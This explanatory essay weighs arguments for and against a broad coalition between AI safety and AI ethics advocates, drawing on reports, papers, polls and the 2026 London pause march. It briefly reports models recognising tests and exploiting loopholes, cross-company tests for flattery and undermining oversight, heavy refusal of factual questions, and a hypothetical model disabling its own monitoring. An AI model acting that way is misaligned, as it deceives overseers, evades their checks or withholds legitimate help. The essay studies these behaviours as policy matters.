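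Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. In the example, a joint test might require a filter to let through at most 2% of dangerous requests and keep each group's refusal rate to at most twice the other's. Both filters would fail, so the company would have to build a better one, perhaps by training it on more examples of the minority dialect. The researchers could reach an incompletely theorized agreement on this test, supporting it for different reasons. But they would still have to choose the two limits, which depend partly on how they weigh a small chance of disaster against frequent unfair treatment.

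Some problems affect both tests for dangerous capabilities and tests for bias. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes. They worry that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed, but tests for bias have the same weakness, because a model that recognises the test might treat people more fairly than it does in ordinary use.

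A test of a model's answers also can't measure how those answers affect the people who read them. That requires human studies, which are slow. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies update their models too often to study every version this way. By the time a careful study is finished, the company may have replaced the model. Researchers could perhaps repeat a few human studies at longer intervals and use automated tests in between, provided they check that the results still agree.

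A company may have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Safety researchers tend to worry about misuse, because the company can't recall the model and users can remove its safeguards. Ethics researchers also ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Better tests could show how dangerous a particular model is, but people would still disagree about how much control a few companies should have.

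### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit commissioned a report on what researchers know about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report lists China among them, but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did civil-society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation.

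Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement by setting out the rival views and explaining what they depend on. In the chapter on jobs, for example, some economists expect modest effects, while others think AI could greatly reduce wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. They also report that early studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but several others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

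This is more useful than a compromise sentence because readers can see what evidence would support each side, but it doesn't show how many contributors hold each view. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government. Contributors can therefore stay involved even if they reject a passage, but outsiders can't tell how widely it is accepted among them.

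The report makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition also drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and is meant to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. Roytburg and Miller had already criticised the 2025 edition for largely neglecting bias and fairness, so the new scope moved the report further from what they wanted.

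Dividing the work between panels makes sense if each has more than enough to do. But in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, it is closer to coexistence than to bridging. With the work divided, the panels could easily miss a problem like that of the two filters, where a safeguard against one harm causes another.

### Cooperation between competitors

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people took part, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from competing AI companies. They produced a list of technical research topics in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They argued that some safety research gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, so rivals can share it, as aircraft manufacturers share safety information.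 The document contains no binding rules for companies or governments. That probably made agreement easier, since a participant could endorse research on controlling AI without accepting any limit on building it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. Each company used its own safety tests, and both published their results that August. OpenAI examined how well Anthropic's models followed instructions, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards and avoided false statements. Anthropic looked for flattery, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to undermine human oversight in OpenAI's models.

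The results of outside tests need interpretation. For example, in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The exercise covered models already on the market, and neither company gave the other a say in whether to release the next one. It was still more demanding than signing a statement, because each company let a competitor publish its products' faults.

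### Company and academic authors on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. The paper, published in September 2026, has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Its academic authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. No author lists an affiliation with Google or Meta.

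The authors define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, and they consider whether better software alone could cause one. AI systems would do more of the research and produce better systems, which would then do still more. But good ideas may become harder to find, and researchers may run short of computing power or data.

Part of this argument fits into an equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Then

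dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much additional researchers help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, Chan and colleagues assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. They call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress fades.

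Earlier research on three areas of AI gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. But this calculation does not account for shortages of computing power and data, and for two of the three areas the 90% range for r extends below 1.

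A sceptic and a believer can both accept the equation and dispute the value of r. Chan and colleagues describe how the historical estimates could be wrong in either direction. They may be too high because computing power was growing rapidly at the same time, which would have made software research look more productive than it was. They may be too low because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

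The authors recommend that policymakers find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Some of their options are much more specific than anything in Pacing the Frontier, the July letter from company employees. These include independent auditors working inside companies and limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. But most of the options appear under the phrase "policymakers should consider", so an author could sign the paper without supporting all of them.

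The paper doesn't record what its authors disagreed about, so readers can't tell which omissions were concessions. It gives no probability for an intelligence explosion, doesn't call for an immediate pause and leaves open how capable a system must be before stricter rules apply. It also lacks figures on how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, which would help most in estimating r. OpenAI and Anthropic, which between them employ three of the authors, presumably have those figures for their own research. The paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report them.

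## What are the arguments for a broad coalition?

Most people who favour a broad coalition start from the need for public support. A research group can do good work with five members, but campaigners who want a law need legislators, who worry about voters. Some add that a small movement of experts will look suspicious even if its intentions are good, or that the various groups already have the same opponent. Others think the groups could agree on particular laws without agreeing on anything deeper.

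### Numbers

Experts with good arguments have to compete for legislators' support with AI companies, which can offer money and jobs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had raised more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety can never match this by persuasion alone and has to ally with groups that already have power over companies and politicians, such as workers, customers and voters. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office about the race to build ever more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

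Many people seem to be potential members of a broad coalition. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but concludes that campaigners must "take side roads". He wants them to talk to parents about their children and to neighbours about data centres first, and to raise extinction later.

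In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give reasons why warning people directly about extinction may not work. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily picture themselves in a story about extinction. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, so their study and the foundation's poll are not independent evidence. A message can also make people more worried without getting them to attend a meeting.

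Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He thinks a badly run movement could ruin both, and he also expects it to lose sight of extinction. Sherman's own career shows how someone with a talent for rousing a crowd can be a liability to an organisation that depends on the trust of officials. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

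McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. This is a strong argument against staying out of politics, but a weaker one for any particular alliance, because members are useful only if they will act on the shared demand. A union, for example, may turn out thousands of people over layoffs but almost nobody over the testing of frontier models. One reader of the Transformer article also pointed out that a coalition recruited entirely from the left would have little influence on a Republican administration.

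### Legitimacy

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different reason for reaching outwards. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers to give jobs and grants to people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research and models from being released. He said this doesn't make its members selfish or their strategies wrong. But someone who simply wanted power would do many of the same things, so outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

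Ngo thinks the AI safety movement seeks power more than most advocacy movements do, for three reasons. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power is useful for almost any goal. They also feel unusual urgency and responsibility, since many expect the rest of the world to act too late. And they have focused on elites with similar motivations, partly because the movement is young and its subject is abstract.

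Second, Ngo claims that societies defend themselves against people who gather power. His examples are criticism of billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, ethicists' questions about whose values AI systems will follow, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. Good arguments for a policy may not prevent such a backlash, because people also look at who would gain power from it. Ngo considers this habit useful because people often invent arguments to justify what they already wanted.

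He also expects the struggle to get harder as more people realise that control of AI is an important kind of power, because those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. A strategy that requires safety advocates to hold power will then become riskier.

Ngo recommends more work that outsiders can recognise as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also wants advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. He expects most of them to start worrying as the evidence accumulates, and then it will matter how they handle confusing and stressful situations. He later added a warning, which he thought might be the most important point in practice, that people should not believe it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well. He argues that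 people who believe this try to control others, provoke a backlash, become more worried and then seek even more control. He would rather they made contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

Even Leicht, who opposes a mass movement, warns that money that flows "too narrowly and visibly" galvanises opponents. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, told the publishers of a 2024 survey that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

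A broad coalition could help with this because no single faction would control it, but the new partners would need a real say in its decisions. If a wealthy AI safety funder writes a bill and then pays a church and a union to endorse it, the funder has become more powerful and has given journalists a better story. On Ngo's argument, an AI safety group that wants legitimacy therefore has to let its partners change its plan, which is more than it would have to do if it only wanted more supporters.

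Readers of Ngo's post objected that OpenAI, his employer, was seeking far more power than any safety group. He added a note saying that big companies seek power too, but that the public already takes this into account. One reader replied that the note understated how unusual OpenAI's ambitions were. Others doubted that AI safety seeks more power than, say, the large environmental organisations. Ngo gave reasons for thinking it does, but no measurements.

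A reviewer raised a more serious objection in a later comment under *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, arguing that American politics polarises almost any issue voters care about and that only electoral reform would change this. Campaigners need voters' attention to pass laws, so they will face a partisan backlash even if they behave impeccably. Good behaviour will therefore protect AI safety less than Ngo hoped, though legitimacy still matters because a group can also lose support through distrust.

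*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to a more recent post by Ngo, makes a related complaint about his emphasis on the community's norms. It argues that a flawed regulator has more effect on the world than a well-mannered blog post. This criticism applies less to the 2024 post, where Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve anything without seeking some power.

### A common cause

McCoy also argues that the groups are fighting the same thing. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are about "symptoms" of an underlying problem, a set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody and are concentrating power in their companies.

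An AI system can't harm anyone until people build and use it. A few companies now make many of the most important decisions about both, with little outside control. On this argument, anyone who wants to prevent harm from AI, whether unfair hiring or human extinction, should want outsiders to be able to overrule those companies.

Members of a broad coalition would not have to agree about what AI can do. Someone who thinks language models only crudely imitate text may fear that companies will push them into hospitals and courts where they don't work, while someone who thinks superintelligence is close may fear that the same companies will build it. Both can support stricter liability, better enforcement of competition law, and inspections. Their worries can also overlap, because a crude system connected to nuclear weapons might cause a catastrophe as surely as a highly capable one.

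But people who agree about who is responsible may still disagree about how bad the harm is. In an online debate about this argument, one commenter observed that wind farms harm wildlife, but that this isn't enough reason to oppose them. Someone who expects AI to do moderate harm and a lot of good will want rules against the particular harms, while someone who expects extinction will want the companies to stop. They are allies until the companies accept the rules, at which point the first person may leave the coalition.

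The remedies can also conflict. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, measures against concentrated power may make it harder to prevent misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and measures against misalignment may make it harder to prevent concentrated power. Suppose a government licenses only three companies to train the most powerful models. Inspectors would have fewer companies to watch, but those companies would face less competition. If the government instead helps fifty companies catch up, none will dominate, but any of them might build something it can't control. Nora Belrose fears an extreme version of this problem, in which enforcing a global pause leads to tyranny.

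This suggests that the coalition should emphasize the word "unaccountable" more than "concentrated". Outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and liability for damage all make companies more accountable, whether there are three or fifty. But even a well-run public laboratory, accountable to an elected parliament, could lose control of a system that nobody knows how to align.

### Agreement without shared reasons

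In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that researchers focused on near-term harms and those focused on long-term risks could make incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a particular action for different reasons. This would require less agreement than the common-cause argument, which depends on both communities accepting one diagnosis.

The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Two judges who disagree about why free speech matters may still have to decide whether a city can ban a particular march. Sunstein explained that people in legal disputes try to agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He thought this helped keep societies stable and let people with different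 beliefs show one another respect.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech". Agreeing on abstract phrases lets people write a constitution together even if they would disagree about how to apply it. Constitutions usually come with courts that can later decide what the phrases mean, but a coalition has no such court. Stix and Maas therefore want AI agreements to stay close to concrete policies. They warn that an agreement on something like "responsible AI development" could hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

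Stix and Maas recommend the method when there is an urgent practical problem and the underlying disagreement is intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. They believed that AI policy in 2021 met both conditions, and they acknowledged that others might dispute this.

Stix and Maas also assumed that a united community has more influence on policy, and gave historical examples. In the early 2000s nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public, most famously in a 2003 exchange between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and missed a chance to persuade politicians to take responsible development seriously. Technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems did better. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with American policymakers and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972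 arms control treaty. These examples are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose only a few, and the two superpowers also had their own reasons to limit an expensive arms race.

They thought both AI communities could support policies such as norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international regulation of military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. One person might support these limits to protect citizens from surveillance now, and another to prevent a future government from making its values permanent.

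Mandatory incident reporting illustrates how such an agreement could work and where it could fail. Suppose a legislature will vote next month on a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to a regulator within 15 days. An ethics group supports it because a record of incidents would help people whom an automated system had wrongly denied welfare payments. A safety group supports it because near misses, such as a model that switches off its own monitoring during a test, could give early warning of something worse. The groups have argued for years about which problem matters more, but with the vote so close, they set that argument aside and write down what they both accept: who must report, which incidents count, the deadline and the fine. Each group then explains the bill to its members in its own way.

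The law passes, and the regulator receives 1,000 reports in its first year. Of these, 950 concern harm to members of the public and 50 concern near misses inside AI companies. The regulator has enough staff to investigate 100 of them.

| How the regulator chooses | Public harms investigated | Near misses investigated |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the reports received | 95 | 5 |
| Cases with actual victims first | 100 | 0 |
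| Cases with the worst possible outcome first | 50 | 50 |

The third row assumes that every near miss could have led to something worse than any of the public harms. The ethics group will find that assumption hard to accept, and the safety group will think the second row does more harm than good. The regulator needs to know why reporting matters when it chooses, but the groups agreed only on what companies must report. They may also disagree about publication. Victims benefit if anyone can read the reports, but a detailed account of how a model helped someone get around a laboratory's security might help criminals.

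Following Sunstein's advice to become more particular, the groups could agree on how to divide the regulator's investigations without sharing a theory of which harms matter most. For example, the regulator could devote 70 of its 100 investigations to public harms and 30 to near misses, then review the division after two years. Agreeing on this would be much easier before the law passed, while each group still needed the other's support. Even then, a budget cut or a sudden increase in near misses could reopen the dispute.

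Stix and Maas foresaw this weakness. They described such agreements as a stopgap, and as potentially brittle because the partners may not know which future question will divide them. They also warned that by agreeing quickly on one policy, the communities might cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. They didn't want the communities to merge or to pretend that they had no differences.

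Stix and Maas describe several earlier proposals. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns, and Stix and Maas took up that call. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, had argued that measures to make society more resilient to long-term catastrophes often bring benefits soon, so people can support them without agreeing on the deeper reasons. This comes closest to Stix and Maas's idea and gives a coalition a practical way to look for measures its members could all support. In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions, about how capable the AI systems are, what impacts they have, how certain those impacts are and how extreme they are. Researchers who answered these questions separately might find that they disagreed less than they thought. It would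 make sense to try this first, because people don't need to work around a disagreement that is only a misunderstanding.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

These arguments would appeal less to ethicists if every warning about extinction made people care less about discrimination. Many critics of AI safety have believed something like this. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

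Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across subjects, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

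Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table gives the regression estimates for people who read about existential risk, where a positive number means they gave higher ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally regard a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

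| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
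| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only result that supports the distraction claim is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, did not replicate the fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms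 than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the finding "rather definitive" and says the existential headlines seem clearly to have increased concern about immediate harms. The first study supports the claim of an increase, but in the third study none of the increases is statistically significant after adjustment. The safer conclusion is that reading a few articles about extinction does not noticeably reduce people's concern about bias or lost jobs.

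The experiments also don't test much of what critics mean by distraction. Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a newspaper has to choose what goes on its front page. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the people who read about extinction can't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about facial recognition. Participants gave their ratings just after reading five headlines, so the ratings are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage.

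Survey experiments are even less informative about money and legislators' time. A foundation that gives $10 million to research on superintelligence can't give the same $10 million to research on discrimination, even if its staff care about both. Congressional staff have so little time for AI that they face a similar choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* may be an example.

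Researchers could test the institutional claim by counting grants and legislative hearings on each subject before and after 2023. They would also need to estimate what funders and legislators would otherwise have done, because one subject might have slowed the growth of spending on the other even if spending on both rose.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has withdrawn it for both individuals and institutions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind deserves some weight, but his examples concern policy and don't show where the money went.

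The same article argues that the harm has run in the opposite direction. Its author thinks the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because it associated the word with AI ethics, and that this made officials less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. A reader added that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only one direction. It doesn't address whether talk of present harms makes people less concerned about extinction, which many safety advocates fear a broad coalition would do.

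## What are the arguments for focused action?

A march in London on 28 February 2026 was a test case for safety advocates who fear that a broad coalition would bury the subject of extinction. PauseAI's British branch and a new group called Pull the Plug led more than 300 people past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI. The march's one official demand, according to PauseAI (2026), was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause.

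### Allies' issues can displace the main demand

The speeches covered much more than a pause. One speaker had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, and Transformer noted that she hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers were worried about the environment or artists' livelihoods. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), written by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise likes AI, described the mood as "generic lefty anti-big-tech". At a public assembly afterwards, the final summary put extinction first in a long list. People at one table reported that they could all agree on letting users hide the buttons for talking to an AI in apps such as WhatsApp.

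Something similar could happen to a law. Suppose five groups campaign together for a bill with five parts: age checks for chatbots, payment for artists, limits on data centres, audits of hiring software, and a cap on the training of the most powerful models. The government offers to pass the first four. Four of the five groups have won what they joined for, so if the coalition decides by majority, it will accept. The safety group gets a law that doesn't address its main worry, and legislators can tell anyone who asks for more that they have already dealt with AI.

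In a debate about PauseAI on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic thought such laws could even do harm. Hardly anyone believes that image generators threaten human existence, so an alliance with copyright lobbyists would do nothing to reduce existential risk. Large AI companies can buy licences for training data, but independent research groups such as EleutherAI depend on open datasets. Strict copyright rules might therefore leave fewer organisations in control of AI.

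PauseAI UK tried to limit dilution by keeping its own name, demands and sign-up page. A full-time PauseAI volunteer, replying to *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, judged that the march had caused little dilution and had brought in more people. The volunteer also thought that people who fear losing power to machines can come to worry about extinction. In the Forum debate, another participant asked whether safety groups had enough influence to win alone. If they don't, they can't get a law passed without allies.

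That reply is strong, but it doesn't help the safety group in the five-part example, which campaigned for the bill and got nothing. The group could protect itself by getting its partners to promise before the campaign that they won't settle without the cap. The London march didn't test such a promise, because nobody offered the marchers anything.

Accounts of the march also differ on who came and whether it changed any minds. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it a great success and says the two main groups were represented in equal numbers, but one PauseAI supporter estimated from sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people. PauseAI's leaders wrote that people worried about present harms had come to support a pause at the assembly. An attendee replied that the organisers had set that demand beforehand, and doubted that anyone had changed their mind.

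### One word with several meanings

A coalition can also form around a word that its members understand differently. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, calls this a conflationary alliance. He got the idea from dozens of informal conversations between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics, in which he asked people whether they were conscious and how they could tell. When they replied with a synonym such as "awareness", he pressed them to describe the mental process they meant.

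In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, Critch recalls hearing seventeen different meanings of "consciousness" in about thirty conversations. These included the ability to examine one's own thoughts, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, and knowing where one's limbs are. He remembers only one person who did not call what they described valuable. Most people seemed surprised when he told them what others had said. He took few notes, so these counts from memory are rough.

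People who mean different things by "conscious" can agree that conscious beings deserve protection. This conflationary alliance is large because the word has many meanings. It lasts only if its members avoid defining the word, on purpose or out of habit, because a definition would split them into smaller groups that each value something more specific. The members agree on a phrase and may not know that they want different things done, whereas partners in the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommended know what they want done and disagree about why.

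Critch suggested that "safety" might be another such word but chose not to argue the case. Some evidence supports the suggestion. *Breaking Down AI Safety* (Hung, 2025) uses "AI safety" for concerns ranging from bias and privacy to existential risk, and Gage found American factions using the term for child protection, fairness and survival.

In a legislature of 101 members, 60 might support "AI safety", with 20 holding each of those three meanings. That majority could split once someone drafts a bill and has to define the term.

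| Meaning of "safety" | Systems the bill covers | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | Chatbots that minors can use | Check ages and block sexual conversations |
| Fairness | Software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit | Publish error rates for different groups |
| Avoiding extinction | The few most powerful models, including any that a company uses only internally | Test for dangerous capabilities and stop training if a model fails |

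Each definition gives 20 members what they wanted and disappoints the other 40. If those 40 lose interest, a comfortable majority becomes a small minority. The members could put all three sets of rules into one bill and vote for one another's parts, which works if few of them strongly object to any part. But they could have made that ordinary political bargain without a shared term.

International AI summits have covered more and more subjects, which Hung thinks risks spreading attention thinly and producing shallow conversations. Hung proposes keeping the broad meetings but adding specialised panels, each with a mix of governments, companies and researchers, that would start with small questions on which agreement is easier. Some safety advocates took a blunter approach and renamed their cause "AINotKillEveryoneism". A commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* thought this name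 stated the central issue well.

A coalition can also avoid much of the problem by asking for an action. The London marchers meant different things by "safety", but they all knew roughly what they were asking company heads to endorse.

### Members a coalition doesn't need

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that winning coalitions tend to be no larger than necessary. In his formal statement, given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, only minimum winning coalitions (those with just enough members to win) form in games where whatever some players win the others lose, everyone is rational and fully informed, and players can pay one another for support.

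In a legislature of 101 members, 51 votes are enough to win. If the winners have $102 million to share, a coalition of 51 gets $2 million each. Adding a 52nd member would reduce each share to about $1.96 million without changing the result of the vote, so the first 51 should turn that member away.

Campaigners for a law usually make concessions to win support. The 52nd supporter may want an exemption for a company in her district or a later starting date. The Great American AI Act, the draft bill that Leicht criticised safety groups for rejecting, contains a much larger concession. It would override state laws, as the industry had long wanted.

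Riker's principle is weaker when a coalition is trying to pass a law. Most of a law's benefits don't shrink when more people share them, so an extra supporter who asks for nothing in return doesn't leave the other members with less. The principle is a reason to refuse members who demand a lot for their support, but many members of a broad coalition may ask for little.

Votes are also uncertain. Riker recognised this when he wrote that people in real politics form coalitions as large as they "believe will ensure winning". Suppose each person who promised support independently has a 95% chance of voting for the bill, and everyone else votes against it.

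| Promised supporters | Chance of at least 51 votes |
|---|---|
| 51 | 7% |
| 52 | 26% |
| 54 | 72% |
| 56 | 94% |
| 58 | 99% |

The 52nd supporter now more than triples the chance of winning. The same figures suggest how much the coalition should concede. If V is the value of the law and c is the value lost through concessions, adding members is worthwhile when

c / V < 1 − P(old) / P(new)

where P is the chance of winning before and after they join. Going from 54 supporters to 56 justifies giving up a little under a quarter of the law's value, but going from 56 to 58 justifies giving up only about 5%. If several supporters might desert together, for example because a party leader tells them to, the coalition needs a larger margin.

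Most bills also have to pass more than one vote. In the United States, a bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A group that doesn't help a bill in the House may still have influence with the senators whose votes the bill needs.

### Partners from one side of politics

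*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety should avoid dividing Americans by party, as climate change has. If campaigners ally with groups on one side, people on the other may stop listening to them. The paper argues that presenting AI as a danger to everyone is unlikely to prevent this, and that advocates should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

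Partisan partners can also put off the coalition's own supporters. Some of the London marchers chanted "Techbros, back in the basement!" *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* expresses disgust at this, and its writer would probably not go to another protest that PauseAI organised with a group the writer disliked. A reader of that account remembered a 2024 protest outside OpenAI at which the most talented speaker condemned the companies over Palestine. PauseAI UK's members later argued at length about the word "techbro", and those who wanted to drop it seem to have won.

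Divisions within a party also matter. In September 2025, Leicht argued in *Threading the Needle* against building an AI safety movement and warned that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". He prefers deals with the tech right. In *The Devil You Know*, he reasons that a fight with safety advocates would strain the tech right's political resources, which gives it a reason to negotiate. If the two sides fight anyway, populists could replace the tech right in the Trump administration, and he thinks AI policy would then be worse for everyone. A safety group that joins the populists against the tech right would risk that outcome.

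Commenters under *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* objected to both parts of this account. One pointed out that some politicians on the right already worry seriously about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis. Another thought that avoiding the left had done damage, because safety-minded people had joined frontier companies and helped them race instead of opposing them.

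The danger of partisanship seems to me to be wrongly classed as an argument for staying small.

A coalition of a teachers' union and a conservative church group is broader than the union alone and probably less partisan. A small group can also be seen as partisan if all its allies in Congress belong to one party. The argument therefore supports politically balanced coalitions over one-sided ones. The 2026 elections are better evidence on it than predictions are.

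### Speed and candour

A small group can decide what to say faster than ten partners who may each have to consult a board. At PauseAI, for example, a leadership team of around twenty people used to set the direction, with different people at each meeting. PauseAI has since handed decisions to a small executive team, which senior volunteers advise.

A small group can also state its real view. In an online discussion of the London march, one advocate argued that even people who work at AI companies tend to hear "superintelligence" and picture a better chatbot, instead of a system that could do science by itself and outmanoeuvre its opponents, and that talk of present harms makes this picture harder to correct. The policies this advocate thinks would help are drastic, such as a treaty with China or a rule that no private individual may own more than eight AI chips. In the advocate's view, politicians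 will consider such policies only if they understand the danger, so a large coalition with a blurred message would not make those policies more likely. The advocate would feel differently if a good policy were already politically feasible and needed only more allies.

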